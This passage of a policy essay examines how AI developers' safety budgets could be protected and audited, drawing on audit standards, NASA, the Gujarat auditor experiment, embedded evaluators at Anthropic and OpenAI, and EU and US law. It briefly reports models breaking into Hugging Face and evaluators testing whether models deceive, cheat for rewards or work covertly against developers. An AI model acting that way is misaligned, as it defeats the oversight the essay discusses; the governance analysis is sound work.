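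The auditors then review requests for extra resources. Safety teams made 60 requests that executives refused or reduced. Suppose the release date was the only reason in six of these cases. If the auditors pick 15 requests at random, they have an 84% chance of including at least one of the six. With 30, the chance is 99%. Large refusals matter more, so the auditors should read all of those and sample the rest. For each request, they should check what the team asked for, the answer, the stated reason and what happened to the risk. They should also look at some requests that executives granted and some refusals to other departments. If executives refuse capability researchers just as often, for equally weak reasons, the company has a general problem with its records, which may have little to do with safety.

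The auditors read the records before interviewing anyone, so that they know what to ask. They speak privately to the people whose requests were refused, and ask what else those people wanted but never requested. They also interview the executive who refused. For one request, he explains that a cheaper experiment would have answered the same question, and an outside specialist agrees. For another, he remembers a conversation about the launch date but wrote nothing down.

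The auditors' report to the board should be short and specific. For example, they might find that an executive moved 30% of the red team's planned chip-hours to a launch without telling the safety committee, and that the team then cancelled two of its five tests. The auditors would rate this as serious and recommend that any cut above 10% go to the committee first. The report would also include management's reply, the name of the person who will make the change and a deadline.

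The auditors don't set the red team's budget. If they did, they would be responsible for it and couldn't give independent assurance on it the following year. The directors have to decide whether to restore the chips or accept the risk.

Three months later, the auditors return. They need more than a memo announcing a new approval rule to close the finding, so they search the records for cuts above 10% made since the rule took effect and check whether the committee saw each one beforehand. They also ask whether the red team ever ran the two cancelled tests.

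This would take a moderate amount of work. In an illustrative plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 80 to 100 days for each audit, so one person could probably do two a year. The more serious weakness is that auditors need something to compare the facts with. If management had planned only 540,000 chip-hours from the start, the red team would have received everything in the plan. The auditors could point out that the plan covered only three of the five tests the team wanted, but deciding whether three were enough would take technical judgement.

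### Who controls the reviewer's money

An executive who dislikes an audit can let the auditors' budget shrink until they have no time for the subject, without interfering in the audit itself. Other fields have dealt with this in different ways, none of which relies on an executive's restraint.

Under the internal audit profession's own standards, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board should approve the audit plan and its budget, according to the accounting firm Plante Moran (2024). Senior managers may offer their views but may not pressure the chief auditor. A guide from the accounting firm BDO, *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, describes how the audit committee discusses and approves the auditors' mandate, resources and budget. Britain's public sector adopted the standards from 1 April 2025, according to *Public Sector Internal Audit Standards* (2025).

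These are professional standards, and a private AI developer can ignore them unless a law, a contract or its own charter requires otherwise. Approval can also be a formality. If the finance director halves the auditors' request before it reaches the committee, the directors may approve the reduced amount without knowing about the cut. The chief auditor should therefore send the original request directly to the committee, with a note of what the auditors would drop at each lower amount. IIA–Australia's *Resourcing Internal Audit* (2023) says there is "no simple formula" for an internal audit budget, so the directors still have to use their judgement.

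American law gives stronger protection to the outside accountants who check the finances of listed companies. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing these accountants, and lets the committee hire its own advisers. The company must fund both at the level the committee considers appropriate, so the finance director can't withhold money from an unwelcome investigation. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, put the section into effect through the exchanges' listing rules.

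The law protects the money by changing who decides, without setting an amount or percentage. This avoids most of the problems of definition that a fixed safety share would cause. The company still pays the accountants, so they aren't fully independent of it financially, but the managers whose figures they check can't stop the payment.

A developer could copy section 301 into its charter. Its safety committee could then hire a technical specialist to investigate a shortened test, and the company would have to pay the bill. But section 301 protects funding only for the people who check safety work. A company could have well-funded auditors and a red team without the chips it needs, and the auditors could only report the shortage.

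### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, but managers cancelled the request. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources, so pressure over costs and schedules could easily influence it. A National Academies committee had criticised much the same arrangement ten years earlier.

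The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, analyse hazards and decide when a part of the shuttle could depart from a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. The board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

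NASA carried out part of this. It first placed the authority with its chief engineer at headquarters, who gave selected senior engineers the power to decide technical questions in their fields. This more centralised version lasted only a couple of years. After Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005, the agency moved much of that power to the engineering departments of its regional centres, such as the Johnson Space Center.

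The principle of separate funding has lasted much longer. The 2021 edition of NASA's rules for managing space-flight projects still provides for technical authorities in engineering, safety and health whose funding is independent of the projects they oversee. An engineer who objects to a project manager's decision can take the dispute up a separate chain of command, as far as the NASA administrator.

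This is weaker than the board's proposal. A centre's director wants the large programmes to keep sending work there, so even though the engineers' money may be separate from a programme, their boss still has a reason to please it. The rules also don't prove that the engineers always have enough money or use their power well, but they show that an organisation can keep separate funding, through several changes of leadership, for people who challenge its projects. An AI developer that made a similar promise in a blog post would lack NASA's advantages of a public inquiry into seven deaths and a Congress that could ask what had happened to the recommendations.

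For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a team that runs dangerous-capability tests with chips from a company-wide account controlled by the board. The vice-president in charge of a launch could dispute the team's results but couldn't shorten its tests by taking its chips. The team would also need authority over how many days testing lasts, because NASA combined the funding with the power to refuse an exception.

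### What protection costs

Protecting a budget from cuts also makes it harder for management to improve. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders after poor results. They would have had less reason to do so if the company had guaranteed that method a certain number of chips. A fixed budget can also make it harder to add safety work in an emergency. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI needed more monitoring quickly, and a rule that tied safety engineers to last January's plan would have slowed the company down.

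Both examples support protecting the total safety budget rather than each team's share. The head of safety could then move people from a failing project to a promising one without asking anyone outside the department, but a product manager couldn't take them. This would give the head a lot of power over small teams, so the auditors should review those moves too.

Idle chips are another cost. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for safety and the teams use 700 on average. If an hour on a chip costs $2, leaving the other 300 idle wastes about $5.3 million a year. The company can lend them out, but the safety team must be able to recall them without an executive's approval, or the loan will gradually become a cut to the safety team's budget.

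A protected team may also spend badly, because it no longer has to defend its requests. A yearly review by outside specialists could replace some of that pressure. The board could lower the budget if the work was poor, but only for written reasons and at a set time when no launch needed the chips.

Protecting one part of safety can also push cuts onto the rest. If a company guarantees chips for alignment research and then needs more for a launch, managers will first consider cutting red-teaming and monitoring. The guarantee might even make the overall allocation worse, because one team would bear a cut that several could have shared. If the guarantee covers only part of safety, auditors would therefore have to watch for cuts to the rest.

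No company can promise never to cut a safety budget. It may run short of money, lose a data centre or discover a danger that needs every available engineer. The rule therefore needs an exception, such as a vote by the board's safety committee within two days, with a recorded reason and a date for returning the resources. Executives who want to keep a launch on track will be tempted to claim an emergency. Auditors can count how often the committee agreed and how often management returned the resources.

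## Outside evaluators and who pays them

Internal auditors can count how often management claimed an emergency, but they work for the company whose decisions they check. Outside evaluators have a different employer, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few of them work inside the companies. Public debate about these arrangements has mostly concerned access and money. Both also matter for checking safety budgets, but an evaluator with excellent access and no financial conflicts of interest may still be assessing something other than safety spending.

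### Testing models, investigating incidents and examining decisions

An outsider can test a model, investigate an incident or examine how a company makes decisions. Only someone who examines decisions can find out whether a safety team got the staff and chips it needed.

Outside evaluators have more practice at testing models than at other kinds of checks. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested for deception, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to work alone on long tasks, among other things. Tests like these can reveal a danger that the company's own red team missed, but not why the team missed it, because the model looks the same whether the team had three weeks or four days to test it.

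An incident investigation comes closer, since it looks back at what people did. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a third researcher examined the company's records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. That is at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Investigators like these could ask whether the monitoring team was short of people before the breach, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong and look mainly at the teams involved.

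An outside evaluator needs the same records and interviews as an internal auditor to examine decisions. In the invented case of the shortened test, an outsider who tested the model in May might have confirmed that the red team's trick worked. But the outsider would have had to read the request and the answer to learn that an executive had cut the requested three weeks to four days.

### Amodei's pledge and Anthropic's choice of Accenture

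On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training behind them. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

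The pledge could cover budgets, though it doesn't mention them. Anthropic's scaling policy includes a commitment on resources, so an evaluator who verified everything in the policy would have to look at budgets.

Six days later, Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that embedded evaluators would be able to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and releases models, and to speak directly to employees. It also admitted that nobody had yet settled what such evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

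Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long run it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That money is neither Accenture's fee nor additional funding for Anthropic's safety teams, so the figure is of little use for estimating the safety budget.

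The two companies already had a partnership, announced in December 2025, under which they run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same article describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

A hypothetical example shows why the evaluators worried about other business as well as the fee. Suppose a consulting firm earns $20 million a year from evaluating a developer and $300 million from helping clients use that developer's models. If a critical report cut the second business by 10%, the firm would lose $30 million, more than it earns from the evaluation. Paying for the evaluation from a neutral fund wouldn't prevent that loss.

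Accenture still has advantages. A large firm with many clients can better afford to lose one than a start-up can, and it has people who know how big organisations make decisions, which is useful for reviewing a budget. But Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A joint business fits badly with that standard, even if it doesn't amount to dependence.

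### METR's place inside Anthropic

Anthropic had also been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. On 15 October it announced the first, with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

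METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, so METR seems to have negotiated well.

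Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts at that level with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's arrangement was also still at an early stage in October, and it gave Accenture less access than METR had.

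SE Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, but in a field this small, a rule against friendships would exclude many of the people able to judge the work.

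The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. The October terms improved METR's right to publish, which gives it some power over Anthropic's reputation but not over a release date or a budget.

### OpenAI's four contracts

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI hadn't mentioned Altman's stronger September promise, and thought the contracts fell short of it.

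Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying whether the company's own tests catch models that deceive, manipulate or cheat to earn rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, can ask for redactions, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI.

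Transluce takes no payment, but its work still depends on OpenAI for compute, devices and workspace. If OpenAI provided too little compute, Transluce would have the same problem as an underfunded red team, and could report the shortage but not fix it.

Two of Transluce's terms would be valuable in a budget review. Transluce will publish which requests for access it made and which OpenAI refused. It will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and it can take disputes directly to that committee. The committee would learn about refusals from someone other than the executives who made them, though in this pilot the refusals concern Transluce's requests for access, not the safety teams' requests for chips.

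Apollo Research has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further test of the company's monitoring. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

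Goodfire, by contrast, will use its interpretability tools to help OpenAI watch and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps with the training cannot easily judge that training independently.

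None of the four published assignments is about how OpenAI divides staff, compute or money. Apollo's and METR's could address this indirectly, for example if the evaluators found that a monitoring system had too few people to follow up its alerts. OpenAI defends the limits by saying that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That defence is reasonable for a first pilot, but it will be much weaker if the second round has the same limits.

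### What METR has examined so far

METR has probably seen more of the developers' internal data than any other outside group. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave it their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what could become public. The exercise assessed companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a new model. That schedule would also suit checks on budgets, because executives can reallocate chips at any time of year.

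METR has come closest to examining the allocation of resources in a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and was separate from the embedded programme. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 140 working days. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

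METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in compute did not, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

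METR therefore had headcounts and compute figures, but it used them to explain the growth of capabilities. With the same kinds of data broken down by team, it could have calculated the share of Anthropic's staff and compute that went to safety, and compared planned resources with actual ones. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* doesn't include this among the assessments proposed to developers, which cover alignment, acceleration, and whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm undetected. An under-resourced monitoring team might lead to a poor result in the last of these without the assessment revealing the decision that caused it.

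The study also shows how secrecy could make a budget review harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would help competitors go faster too, which is the risk METR worries about.

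McCandlish's argument is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for safety budgets. Anthropic lists compute among the information it considers commercially sensitive, so it might try to redact a table of chip-hours by team. But a statement that the red team got 60% of its planned chips would not reveal the total or the experiments. Anthropic has already published percentages of this kind. McCandlish would be the person to ask about them, since he is again the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

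### A small sector with more money than before

METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October 2026, while Anthropic has about 5,300. Donations fund METR's work, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures aren't fully comparable because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but METR can clearly afford to hire more staff.

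Vals AI, a commercial evaluator that tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced $40 million of new investment. Kevin Werbach, who leads an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that the sector was still "not robust enough".

More funding doesn't quickly increase the number of experienced evaluators. The same few organisations have staff inside OpenAI or Anthropic, or soon will, and each person who examines a training run is unavailable for other work. A review of safety budgets would strain these organisations less, because accountants could do most of it.

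### Why evaluators need to hear from staff

Most of what the public knows about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips came from people who had worked on or near the team. OpenAI published no record of the requests it refused. When budgets are secret, evaluators can't ask for records of a request they don't know about, and employees may be the only people who can tell them about it.

Employees can be wrong. METR gave little weight to an earlier staff survey, and also to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. An evaluator can use what employees say to decide where to look, but should rely on the compute records and the executive's reply to determine what happened.

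OpenAI's terms make such leads harder to get. It approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Many requests for chips, and complaints when they are refused, would presumably be there. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

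Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the head of a red team told Apollo that her three-week test had been cut to four days. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and without records Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and a refusal to confirm would look suspicious. But an employee may say nothing if she knows that OpenAI keeps a list of approved speakers and will see what she has said before publication.

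### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and both linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.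 He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI said all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it didn't want to argue about the details in public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

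Outsiders can't tell who is right, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen the investigation. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same information or breaching its former employees' privacy. But an employer that wanted to punish contact with evaluators could also describe that contact as mishandling information. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, which is some evidence against that fear.

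The dispute affects other staff whoever is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a refused request for chips now has to guess whether the number of chips is sensitive information. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by listing in writing the subjects that any employee may discuss privately with an approved evaluator, including requests for staff and compute. METR has proposed private staff interviews as a standard condition. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would help those who go beyond the list.

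### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

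The four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected about half the plants for a new system, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the plants choose them. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Other technicians later repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

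Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, and the worst polluters cut the most.

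This is stronger evidence than the studies of drug trials because the researchers assigned plants to the new rules at random, so other differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. But they changed appointment, pay and checking together, so the experiment doesn't show what a central pool would achieve if developers still chose their evaluators. The higher fee may have mattered too, since some auditors under the old system probably earned too little to take honest measurements.

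The result applies best to the parts of a safety budget that someone can count. A second auditor can recount the red team's chip-hours or reread a sample of refused requests, as the technicians in Gujarat remeasured the smoke. If the second auditor rechecks one finding in five at random, a first auditor who has falsified five findings has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. No instrument can measure whether a refused experiment was worth running. Two honest specialists may disagree about it, so a recheck would prove little.

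AI also has very few developers and very few evaluators. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one plant could work for hundreds of others, but an evaluator who upsets OpenAI or Anthropic loses a large share of its potential frontier work. Dependence on a single client is therefore more dangerous in AI, which is a reason to copy the Gujarat experiment. Random assignment would also be harder, because only a handful of organisations may be competent to do the evaluations and some will have conflicts of interest.

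The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could punish them, which is probably why honest reports led to less pollution. A truthful report that a developer had given its red team too few chips would embarrass the company, but the team might not get more unless a board or regulator was willing to act on the report.

### Four ways to pay

Developers can pay evaluators directly or through an industry levy that goes into a common pool. Charities or governments can pay instead. The table shows how each arrangement does on the five tests of independence.

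| Test | Direct fee | Pooled levy | Philanthropy | Public funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Developer chooses and can replace the evaluator | Pool can assign one, if its rules say so | Donors choose whom to fund, but the developer chooses whom to admit | An agency can assign one |
| Pay | Developer can end the contract | No single developer can stop it, though the industry together might | Developer can't stop it, but donors can | Developer can't stop it, but politicians can |
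| Budget | Contract sets staff, days and compute | Pool can set staff and days; compute may still come from the developer | Evaluator sets its staff; developer controls days on site and often compute | Agency sets staff and days within its own budget |
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Could be a condition of membership | Whatever the developer grants | Law can require it |
| Power | Usually advice, and publication if the contract allows it | Pool can guarantee publication | Publication, subject to agreed redactions | Publication, and orders if the law allows them |

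Direct fees are the quickest way to get a large team, and they make the developer pay for the risk it creates. But the same system failed in Gujarat. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with bad news has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" A multi-year contract would reduce the pressure, though the developer would still decide whether to renew it.

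Philanthropy has worked surprisingly well for METR, which can't lose a fee over its findings. But a charity still depends on the developer for access, and the developer can let that access lapse without affecting the charity's income. Donors may also have interests. If some of the equity that Anthropic's founders have pledged to charity reached evaluators through a foundation, the evaluators' funding would rise and fall with the value of a company they examine. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees is a sensible precaution that other evaluators could copy.

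Public funding is the only one of the four that comes with a plausible claim to legal power. It doesn't guarantee independence, as complaints from Federal Aviation Administration staff showed. A government enthusiastic about the industry can also underfund the agency that evaluates it. President Trump praised AI executives in 2026 for their "tremendous self-policing", so American evaluators would be unwise to depend entirely on federal funds.

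A pooled levy looks like the best way to fund reviews of safety budgets, provided that the developers don't run the pool. It needn't be expensive, since a levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's reported revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $16.8 million in three months, more than METR received in all of 2024. But if developers chose the pool's directors, they could cut every evaluator's funding at once. If the pool were voluntary, a developer could leave as soon as it received a bad report.

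To follow the Gujarat model fully, the pool would also have to choose each developer's evaluator. It could keep a list of five or six qualified teams, assign one to each developer at random for two years, and then rotate them. A developer could object to a team for a stated reason, such as a security risk or work for a rival, and someone at the pool would decide whether the objection was fair. Accounting firms could join the teams if they had no other significant business with the developer. Under the open letter's terms, Accenture could then review OpenAI if it had no such business with OpenAI, but it could not review Anthropic.

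## What laws and public commitments require

A levy to pay for outside evaluators would probably need a law, because it would be hard to sustain if a developer could opt out after a bad report. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed rules for frontier developers, but none appears to require a company to publish its safety budget or give its safety teams a minimum amount. Two voluntary texts come closer, because they mention resources directly.

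### Resources in the Seoul commitments and the EU code

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Other companies joined later. In commitment VI, the signatories promise to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out the rest. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed to publish the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds.

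Resources are therefore sufficient if they keep risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company short of safety staff could raise a threshold instead of hiring. The commitments also include no inspector and no penalty for breaking them. OpenAI signed them in the month it disbanded its Superalignment team, just after Jan Leike had complained publicly about compute. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the team had been given sufficient resources.

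The EU code is more precise. In Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories commit to "allocating appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models). These resources include staff, money, compute and information. In Commitment 9, they also promise enough resources to track and report serious incidents.

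The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice or something better. Best practice depends on what developers of such models accept as best. A company could therefore defend a small safety budget by arguing that its competitors think a similar one is enough. At present it would struggle to prove that, because its competitors don't publish their budgets either.

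An auditor working under the code could probably examine a safety budget. Signatories must have someone assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that their measures against systemic risk are adequate, and they may give this job to a head of internal audit. The glossary's definition of systemic risk mitigations includes governance measures, among them those on resource allocation in Commitment 8, so the auditor should also check how resources are allocated.

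The code also requires signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the "access and other resources" that the company gave its internal evaluation teams and any independent outside evaluators. In the invented case of the shortened test, the company would presumably have to disclose that the red team was given four days and how much compute it was given, but it wouldn't have to disclose that the team had asked for three weeks.

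The AI Office might also not learn about the four days until about three weeks after the release. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the office can let a company acting in good faith send it up to 15 business days later. The company must first send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead, but this doesn't have to describe the evaluators' resources.

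The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. It can also ask for evidence of key decisions about risk, which might include the refusal of a large request for compute. Where publication is necessary, the company releases only a summary. It can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, which needn't mention staff or compute.

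### How the Commission can enforce the Act

Developers can comply with the AI Act without following the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta, for example, declined to sign the code. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls.

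It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the $16.8 billion a quarter that Mowshowitz reported, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. That is enough to influence a launch decision, unlike most of the American penalties.

But the fine is for breaking the Act, which requires developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but doesn't set a safety budget. To fine a company for underfunding its red team, the Commission would have to show that the shortage led to a breach, such as a failure to properly assess a serious risk. A company's description of its evaluators' resources could help prove this, so the duty to report those resources may matter more than the promise to provide appropriate ones.

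### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must explain the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require an outside audit or a set level of staff or compute for safety work. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

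Since a company must follow its published framework, California could enforce a promise about resources if the framework contained one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains such a promise, but thezvi points out that the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. He takes this as proof that Anthropic will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a careful lawyer would keep goals the company expects to revise out of a document that carries fines. Under either explanation, the law gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce.

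SB 53 also protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An employer can't punish them for making a report to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and keep their directors informed about them.

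The head of the red team in the invented case would probably count as a protected employee, but she would struggle to meet the legal test. Four days of work produced inconclusive evidence, so she can't point to a specific danger. The decision that left her without a finding therefore also weakens her legal protection. She would be better protected if the company's framework had promised enough time for testing, because she could then report a breach of it.

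New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A specialised office may read the frameworks more closely than a busy attorney general would. But like SB 53, the Act gives no auditor the right to examine a safety budget.

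Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These could cover a safety budget directly if the auditor checks a company against its own framework and the framework includes a promise about resources. Without such a promise, an audit might still uncover a budget decision indirectly. If the framework called for five tests and the company ran three, the auditor would ask why, and might learn that an executive had reassigned the computer chips to a product launch. Even this would be difficult if the framework promised only "appropriate testing", because the auditor would have no set number of tests to check against.

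Two California bills from 2025 deal with who would do such checks. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. Neither bill was about safety budgets. A certifier could have asked to see a developer's safety budget, but a developer that objected might have gone to a different certifier.

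SB 813's defence could have led developers to spend less on safety, because protection from lawsuits weakens their financial reason to prevent injuries. Dario Amodei now opposes such protection, writing in the essay thezvi discusses that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability".

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

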